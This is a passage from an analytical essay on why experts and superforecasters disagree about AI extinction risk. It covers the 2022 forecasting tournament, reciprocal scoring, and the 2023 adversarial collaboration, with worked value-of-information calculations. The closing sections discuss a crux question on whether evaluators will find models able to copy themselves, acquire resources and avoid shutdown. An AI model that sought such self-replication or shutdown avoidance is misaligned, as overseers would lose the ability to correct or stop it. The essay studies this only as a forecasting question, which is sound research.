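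Values were 30% of the roots on this topic, compared with 11% on existential risk, though causal claims were still the largest type, at 42%. Guests also mention values more often when they talk about relationships. After accounting for that, the excess of value disagreements could easily be due to chance, as could the excess of disagreements over definitions. The comparison is based on 59 conclusions.

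The contrast is still some evidence against the worry that language models find causal disputes everywhere, because the same models found plenty of value disputes when guests such as Huberman stated their values. It provides little evidence where guests left their values unstated, as they did with 42.5% of the value premises in the revised study. The models then had to infer the value, and the simplest one that completes an argument is usually a truism, such as that extinction is bad. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking to cure cancer.

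### Stated reasons and causes of belief

The reasons people give for a belief may differ from what caused them to hold it. Sometimes a person reads an argument, finds it convincing and later repeats it. But people can also reach a view in some other way and find arguments for it afterwards, often without noticing. Truong and colleagues assume only that their speakers were trying to be coherent, not that they were sincere, and they make no claim about what caused the differences.

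The surveys of toxicologists show that a transcript could miss much of what shapes an expert's judgement. If two toxicologists argued in an interview about studies in mice, a language model would correctly record a causal or factual disagreement but miss any influence of their worldviews. Similarly, a fondness for technology might make LeCun's comparison with jet engines seem more persuasive, but the transcript would include only the comparison.

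Values are also poor grounds for a probability estimate. Disgust at robots is not evidence that they will kill anyone, and a guest who understands this won't offer it as an argument. We should therefore expect guests to voice few disagreements about values when they argue about the likelihood of catastrophe, whether or not values influence their estimates.

It is just as hard to tell how interests affect experts' opinions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He was then at Meta, which released many of its models openly, while people worried about catastrophe often want to restrict access to powerful models. He has since become executive chairman of AMI Labs, another AI developer, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Yampolskiy has built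 a career on the dangers of AI. Either man's work may have shaped his opinion, or his opinion may have led him to the work.

Some guests attributed their opponents' beliefs to psychological or cultural causes. Six pessimists blamed complacency or denial, arguing in part that people find the risk too unsettling to face. Two optimists blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers, and another thought clever men feared losing their status as the cleverest.

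Researchers can test whether an argument causes a speaker's optimism by checking whether the optimism weakens when the argument fails. Ten speakers justified their optimism by saying they saw no route to superintelligence. AI has advanced very quickly since many of those interviews, and *Pacing the Frontier* says that full automation of AI research could be close. If the lack of a visible route reassured the ten speakers, they should be more worried now. A speaker who now gives a different argument for the same conclusion probably had some other cause for it, although someone who started with several good arguments could reasonably lose one and stay fairly calm. Researchers could look for such switches in the transcripts of guests Fridman has interviewed more than once, including Sam Altman of OpenAI.

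## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a competition in which 169 people estimated the probability of disaster from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. Participants had to engage with people who disagreed with them, and could earn money by persuading one another.

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. (A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar swaps the two totals, but its results table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.) Both groups answered the same questions and eventually saw each other's arguments, so neither the wording nor unfamiliarity with the other group's arguments should explain much of the difference between their answers.

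### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explained the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
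3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise a final time.

The tournament had 59 questions. All participants had to answer the ones about existential risks and a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as AI progress. They also explained their forecasts in writing. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

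The institute invited experts from universities, companies and think tanks and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and staff chose among them based on publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. The superforecasters also chose whether to take part, and three told Karger that they wouldn't because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working to prevent disasters to spend months on forecasts. If so, the true gap between the two groups could be wider than the tournament found.

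### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 based on the accuracy of the short-range forecasts. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people the highest expected reward for stating the probability they really believe.

A common rule of this kind imposes a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for stating 10%, 0.10 for stating 0% and 0.13 for stating 30%.

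Paying forecasters once the outcome is known doesn't work for extinction by 2100, since few people care about a small payment that far away and nobody could collect it if humanity had died out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because of its "slow accuracy feedback". The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what superforecasters and experts will say and earn more the closer they get. If you expect those people to reason well, your best guess at their answer should be close to your best guess at the truth.

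Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid one third for accuracy and another third for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the rest no incentive. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting a popular mistake, so the organisers also asked participants for their own long-range forecasts, which were unpaid. These forecasts produced the tournament's well-known figures. Because they were unpaid, the estimates of AI risk resemble ordinary survey answers, although participants had spent four months on the subject, unlike most survey respondents.

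### Twelve per cent and two per cent

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
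| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The tournament defined extinction strictly. Some participants argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, an argument that applies to extinction but hardly to catastrophe. Neither the definition of extinction nor that of catastrophe covers a future in which everyone survives but AI permanently takes control, so the experts' 3% isn't comparable with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, which included permanent disempowerment.

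Opinions also varied widely within each group. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. So at least three of the 29 AI experts who answered gave a lower estimate than the typical superforecaster.

By a rough calculation, whether someone was an AI expert or a superforecaster would explain at most about 17% of the variance in their estimates. This assumes that the AI experts' estimates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that the superforecasters' estimates varied as much. On that curve, having three of the 29 experts at or below 0.24% implies a standard deviation of at least 2, so about a third of the experts would have given estimates below 0.4% or above 19%. The calculation relies on only three people, but the spread would have to be much smaller for group membership to predict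 an individual's estimate well.

Both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, so a low estimate of AI risk didn't mean indifference to it. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only at the end of the tournament, when they were asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention.

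### Four months later

In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Their final forecasts were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure only fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. The experts accounted for all of this narrowing, because the superforecasters also lowered their forecast slightly.

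Even the experts' shift may not be due to persuasion. Karger mentions news during the tournament as another possible cause. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts greatly distorted the final figures, but considers them a serious problem for measuring how much opinions changed.

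Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. If participants had been carefully weighing shared evidence, each side should have treated the other's considered opinion as evidence. They may instead have looked for confirmation of what they already believed, which people do more freely when events can't soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

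That pattern also has an innocent explanation, which Karger gave in the interview. Exponential growth looks much like no growth at the beginning, so someone who sincerely expects AI to transform the world by 2070 may agree with a sceptic about 2024.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and general pessimism

Perhaps the experts were simply gloomier people. The tournament offers a test of this, because it covered other ways for humanity to end. These are the median estimates of extinction by 2100:

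| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

People who expect the worst of everything should also give higher estimates of the risk from asteroids, but the experts didn't. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every danger. It also shows that they could give very low estimates when they thought them appropriate.

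But asteroid risk is easier to estimate, because scientists can work out roughly how often large asteroids have hit the Earth. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggested that values affect people's judgements of unfamiliar technologies, and temperament may likewise have more influence where there is little evidence. There is no record of past human extinctions from nuclear war to consult, and the experts' estimate of that risk was seven times the superforecasters'. The gap for AI was more than five times as large as the gap for nuclear war in percentage points, but almost the same as a ratio. If temperament multiplies a person's estimates by a roughly constant factor, the ratio is the better comparison, and it shows no unusual disagreement about AI for temperament to explain.

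The nuclear and AI figures come from different experts, though, and there were only about ten for nuclear war. Both groups were judging the danger they studied. They may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or chosen their field because they already feared that danger.

Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these correlations as high. This is some of the best evidence so far that a person's estimate of AI risk depends on something broader than their opinion of AI.

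Something other than temperament may explain why people who give high estimates for one risk also give them for others. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they believe the world to be, for example in whether they trust governments to respond well to a new threat. Such a belief could be reasonable. The risks may also be connected, since someone who expects AI to help terrorists design a virus should raise their estimates for both AI and engineered pandemics. People may also use small numbers differently, with some writing 1% and others 0.01% to mean "very unlikely". The experiment in which examples of rare events lowered the public's estimates nearly a millionfold is a reason to take this possibility seriously. When the researchers repeated it without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still offered.

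These correlations also can't show whether participants distrusted technology or expected disaster in general, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are technologies too. The institute has the data to compare participants' answers about AI with their answers about natural causes, which could help. If those who feared AI also gave unusually high estimates for asteroids and volcanoes, general pessimism would be the better explanation. If their estimates were high only for dangers that people create, distrust of technology would become more plausible.

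### Agreement about AI, disagreement about its effects

The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about the consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

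Karger and colleagues also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups gave surprisingly similar median forecasts on the short-range questions. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that forecasts drive risk estimates, in which people are more worried because they expect faster AI progress over the next few years.

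AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. This roughly tenfold disagreement is about the consequences of AI, and as a ratio it is at least as large as their disagreement about extinction.

A survey after the tournament asked people to suppose that two events would happen by 2070. One was the arrival of AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world just as profoundly. The other was a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%.

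| Extinction by 2100, supposing | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AI as the cause) | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| A year of explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |

Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates only from nine to six, so the groups disagreed about more than AGI's arrival date. Assuming explosive growth reduced the ratio to three, and the estimates were closer still (5% and 3%) when the question allowed until 2200 for extinction to happen. Differing forecasts of how quickly AI will change the economy may therefore explain a good part of the gap, though not all of it. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered these questions, which also described extinction more loosely than the tournament had.

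### Personality, community and thin debate

Readers of the institute's announcement suggested other explanations. One proposed neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and distress. Neurotic people might start from a strong assumption that the world is dangerous. This would fit the correlation between estimates of different risks, and it might explain why people who agreed about the next few years disagreed so much about the end of the century.

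The same reader thought that the experts who took part were probably high in openness, a trait that includes a taste for unusual ideas. Spending months on a forecasting competition is normal among superforecasters but odd for most experts, so the experts willing to do it might also be unusually willing to believe in an odd-sounding danger. But if openness were the main cause, we would expect the gap between the two groups to be much wider for AI than for nuclear war, which is a conventional fear. Measured as a ratio, the gap was barely wider for AI.

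These are guesses, and the sources on the tournament contain no personality scores to test them with. A similar study could easily collect such scores, since participants already spend many hours answering questions and a standard personality questionnaire takes a few minutes.

Recruitment may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' estimates may partly reflect the movement's opinions. They evidently weren't just repeating its best-known figures, though. In *The Precipice*, a book widely read in the movement, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The tournament's experts gave less than a third of his figure for AI and more than five times his figure for nuclear war, even though they were estimating extinction,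 a narrower outcome. A direct test would compare the AI experts who had been to a meetup with those who hadn't, but with about 30 people it would detect only a large difference.

Participants also complained that the debate was too limited to change anyone's mind. They communicated through written comments on a website, mostly with a dozen or so people they knew only by username. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the subject. Karger, who read the comments, saw some excellent discussions and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert cited Ord's figure, a superforecaster replied that it was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. The institute's 2023 follow-up gave a smaller group far more time on AI alone, which makes it a better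 test of this complaint.

### Whose forecasts have held up

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of new biological catastrophes. The results differed greatly depending on whether the analysis used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

Reciprocal scores, available before any question had resolved, measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts rather than events. Within both groups, participants with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Karger and colleagues add that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups were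 about equally good at predicting the experts.

In September 2025 the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by then. (The total was now 172, presumably because the institute counted different dates and parts of a question separately.) Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

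| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four events weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models produced all of them. If we treat them as one event, the averages favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 or so we would get by multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent. This is still evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. It also shows that the two groups agreed less about AI's abilities than their similar dates for bestsellers suggest.

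Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, but experts did so by more. Experts had expected faster technical progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI, where progress was fast.

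Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts judging their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the existing trend.

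The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the better short-range forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI. This doesn't show that the worried and the unworried judge extinction risk equally well, because their short-range forecasts were so similar that the outcomes could hardly have separated them. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear arsenals, and skill at those may have little to do with judging whether people can control a superhuman machine.

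More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

AI has advanced so quickly since the tournament that more evidence is already available. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of newer forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July.

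The experts' advantage was only relative, since AI researchers also seem to have underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

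The superforecasters were thus badly wrong about AI's abilities. They have a better record so far on its wider effects. Most forecasters expected little change in employment or total economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The tournament's widest disagreements, over explosive growth and extinction, were about these wider effects.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI's abilities should still have made them more worried, and the institute's later expert panel tracks whether they have revised their estimates. Their 2022 answers suggest that any revision might be small. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, half of what the AI experts in the same survey gave without that assumption.

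## How far the two sides moved in the 2023 adversarial collaboration

Participants in the 2022 tournament complained that its debates were too shallow to change anyone's mind. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, a single subject, moderated video calls and enough paid time for each side to understand the other's case. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

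The typical members of the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart and finished about 20 apart. Most of that movement seems to have had little to do with the debate.

### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the staff or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The 11 concerned participants came mostly through referrals. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested names, and the institute then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew AI well. It wanted people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10% and could explain why.

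The organisers therefore selected both sides on the outcome. This makes the sample useless for judging how well profession predicts risk estimates.

How the participants were chosen also affects how much persuasion we should expect. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament where people argued about these risks, and had ended with forecasts below 1%. The institute had in effect picked people who had heard the case for worry and remained unconvinced. The concerned participants were recommended as clear advocates of their view, so they were probably not undecided either. Undecided people might have moved much further than either group.

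The question was also broader than the tournament's. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. It had to be caused by AI and begin before 2100. Perhaps partly because the question was broader, two of the sceptics started above 1%. Three of the concerned participants started at 10% or less.

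### Eight weeks of reading and calls

The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to a maximum of 80 hours. The median sceptic worked the full 80 hours, while the median concerned participant worked 31.

The sceptics also had more to study than the concerned participants, who had no equivalent programme on the sceptical case. The institute asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists in AI risk. If exposure to the other side's arguments were enough to change minds, the sceptics should have moved more.

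Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes together. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times because the tone had turned combative.

At the end, the staff asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the answers matched fairly well. People on both sides wrote that the sceptics' best arguments were the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everybody and the lack of real-world evidence. For the case for worry, their answers included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and incentives that discourage caution. A sceptic with the alias Blake wrote in the voice of the other side, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

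The match wasn't perfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics left out the argument at the top of the concerned side's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics were also much more likely to mention precaution, the idea that a terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely, which is a reason to act on a 1% risk but not to raise the estimate.

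The researchers themselves judged how closely each side's imitations resembled the other side's genuine arguments. A stricter test would have asked outsiders to tell the two apart. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, these 11 sceptics clearly knew the arguments, so Field's suggestion that scepticism comes mainly from not having read about alignment doesn't fit them.

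### The estimates before and after

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants' median | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap as a ratio | 250 | 167 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The gap between the two sides shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, moving from 0.1% to 0.2% is as big a change as moving from 10% to 18%. Percentage points are the better measure for someone deciding how much a disaster matters in practice, but they barely show changes in the sceptics' very low estimates. The concerned side accounted for practically all the movement in percentage points, while the sceptics accounted for nearly two fifths of it in log-odds.

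The sceptics did not clearly become more worried. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one didn't change. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. If movers had been equally likely to go either way, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so something probably pushed this side's estimates down.

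The two sides' final estimates nearly overlapped, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried of the concerned participants at 2.4%. The sceptics differed much more among themselves, with final estimates from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold range.

### Why people moved

These are the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, with the reasons they gave:

| Before | After | Reason |
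|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without quickly wiping people out |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public attention made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Important people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' effect on related species was less bleak than assumed |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation in the EU and the US now seemed somewhat likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

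OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Rosenberg and colleagues count three of the six, who began at 60%, 25% and 21%, as crediting policy responses. These three account for 38 of the 55 points by which the six lowered their estimates. The one who began at 21% is a borderline case. This person attributed the change to thinking harder about regulation, which weeks of forecasting questions may well have prompted.

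The headline figure depends even more heavily on outside events. The concerned side had 11 people, so its median was the estimate of the person in the middle, who was the same participant both times. That participant went from 25% to 20% because the world's reaction had exceeded expectations. If that estimate had not changed, the concerned side's median would have stayed at 25%.

Only the participant who began at 65% clearly credited the discussions with lowering their estimate, and this person had not become much less worried about AI. The forum and the forecasting questions had made it seem more plausible to them that an AI would take control but leave people alive, at least for a while. The study's question counted that as a catastrophe only if it led to extinction or collapse, so their estimate fell.

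The sceptics' reasons were more varied. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after coming to think that an AI might have no connection with people. Another became more worried on learning how seriously a particular person took the risk, but still ended up going from 3% to 2%, partly because new restrictions on open-source AI seemed likely to slow the technology down. A third raised the estimate on noticing that a collapse would count as well as extinction, then lowered it part of the way after working out that an economy small enough to count as a collapse would mean the death of at least 85% of humanity. The third sceptic's changes came partly from working out what the question meant.

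One of the most sceptical participants guessed on a call that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. A forecast that someone expects to raise later is too low now, so the participant raised theirs tenfold, though it was still tiny.

The study had no control group of similar people who gave estimates in April and again in May without debating in between. It ran during two of the most eventful months in the AI debate up to then. News would have affected both groups, so the difference between them would have shown the effect of the participants' debate. Without that comparison, we have only the participants' own explanations, and people are not always right about what changed their minds.

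### How much one answer can teach

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk if it were. The staff used these figures to calculate the participants' estimates of the risk if the answer were no.

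The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether one of them would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can make effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". It named ARC Evals, now called METR, but a similar project would also count. Blake and a concerned participant called Yael gave these answers:

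| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Yael's last figure follows from the other three. The estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the present estimate, so the last figure is (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5)/0.685, or 19.4.

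The *value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. If the answer moves an estimate from *b* to *a*, the amount learned is

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

D is how much better the new estimate should score than the old one under a standard rule for grading forecasts, if the new one is right. The value of information is the average of D after a yes and D after a no, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. To make the result easier to read, the researchers divide it by the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen.

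The evaluator question scores 1.35% of that maximum for Yael and about 0.01% for Blake. Both scores are tiny, but no question scored very high. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for the typical concerned participant was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates (2.43%). For the typical sceptic, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would raise their estimate to 5% or more (1.15%). Participants' own favourite questions scored higher, with a median of 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

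The typical participant on either side expected to learn nothing about AI risk from several popular topics, including faster economic growth in the United States, compulsory testing of AI models, and whether AI becomes a party-political issue. Another question was whether AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither side thought that a yes would change their risk estimates much, and the concerned participants even expected that it would make them slightly less worried.

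### How much one answer can narrow a gap

The *value of discrimination* applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), where *a* and *b* are their estimates. This equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds. The value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once a question's answer is known. It is positive if the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement and negative if it is expected to increase it.

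For Blake and Yael the figures are:

| | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.227 | 5.00 | 1.135 |
| After a yes | 0.303 | 5.29 | 1.603 |
| After a no | 0.192 | 4.81 | 0.923 |

Calculating the expected disagreement requires a single probability of a yes, but Blake gave 15% and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers pool these by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, and the square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is then 0.2217 × 1.603 + 0.7783 × 0.923, or about 1.074, which is 5.35% less than the current disagreement.

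Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs, and Blake and Yael were the median pair on this question. It was the best question for 49 of the pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The second-placed question was best for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but the second figure seems slightly wrong. The gap would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is about 21.7 (0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2). Rounding can't explain the difference. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 gives 21.48, but 5.35% is the fall in the product of the two gaps, and the gap in points falls by less.

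The same slip appears in the report's example of a question that widens disagreement, which concerns alignment researchers changing their minds. A concerned participant called Riley started at 30% and a sceptic called Claire at practically zero. The report gives their expected gap as 33.1 points, which is 30 increased by the 10.33% rise in the product, but Riley and Claire's own forecasts imply 32.9.

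The correct figure for Blake and Yael is 21.7, and the best question in the study should bring them about 1.0 point closer together instead of 1.2. This hardly affects the conclusion. A bigger problem for comparing questions is that people's estimates changed during the study, as the Forecasting Research Institute warns on its *adversarial-collab* data page. Yael's starting estimate, for example, was 22.9% for the evaluator question but 17.5% for one about robots.

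### Closer together if nothing happens

A good crux can push the two sides further apart, depending on the answer. If the answer to the evaluator question is yes, Yael's risk estimate would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, which would widen the gap between them. The gap would narrow only if the evaluators find nothing so alarming by the end of 2030, because Yael would then be somewhat reassured. The average gap falls because a no is the likelier answer.

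Yael can't expect to be reassured on average, though. As the very sceptical participant reasoned on the call, if you expect the evidence to lower your estimate, you should lower it now. With Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes instead of the pooled figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so all of the expected narrowing comes from Blake's lower forecast.

The question is therefore most useful for pairs who disagree about whether AI will gain these abilities at all. Riley put the chance of a yes at 55%, and Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1%. Learning the answer is expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, over four times as much as for Blake and Yael.

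Many sceptics would also react more strongly than Blake to a yes. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%. If the concerned side stayed at about 25%, the ratio between the sides would fall from 250 to 25, a much greater change than eight weeks of debate produced. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, so this possibility adds very little to the average.

The concerned participants weren't sure whether evaluators finding these abilities should make them more or less worried. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the abilities in time, or thought the two effects might cancel out.

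All of these calculations assume that people will react as they predicted, and the study gives some reason to doubt that. Participants predicted on two occasions what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned side's median risk estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought, well above its starting point, but 17% after an hour's thought, well below it. The concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet in the same two months three of them became less worried because of how governments and the public were responding, including one whose estimate fell from 60% to 30%.

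### The evaluator question in 2026

The question can't resolve as no until it closes on 31 December 2030, four years from now. It can resolve as yes sooner, but only if an evaluator concludes that the best models have all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely imitate it. Each evaluator applies its own standards, and if they disagree, a panel decides.

The answer depends heavily on how strictly "avoid shutdown" is interpreted. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the LessWrong forum argued that one version of this requirement is much harder to meet than the rest, because the most advanced models run on specialised hardware. The reader thought that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. The answer could therefore be no even if an AI were extraordinarily capable in most respects.

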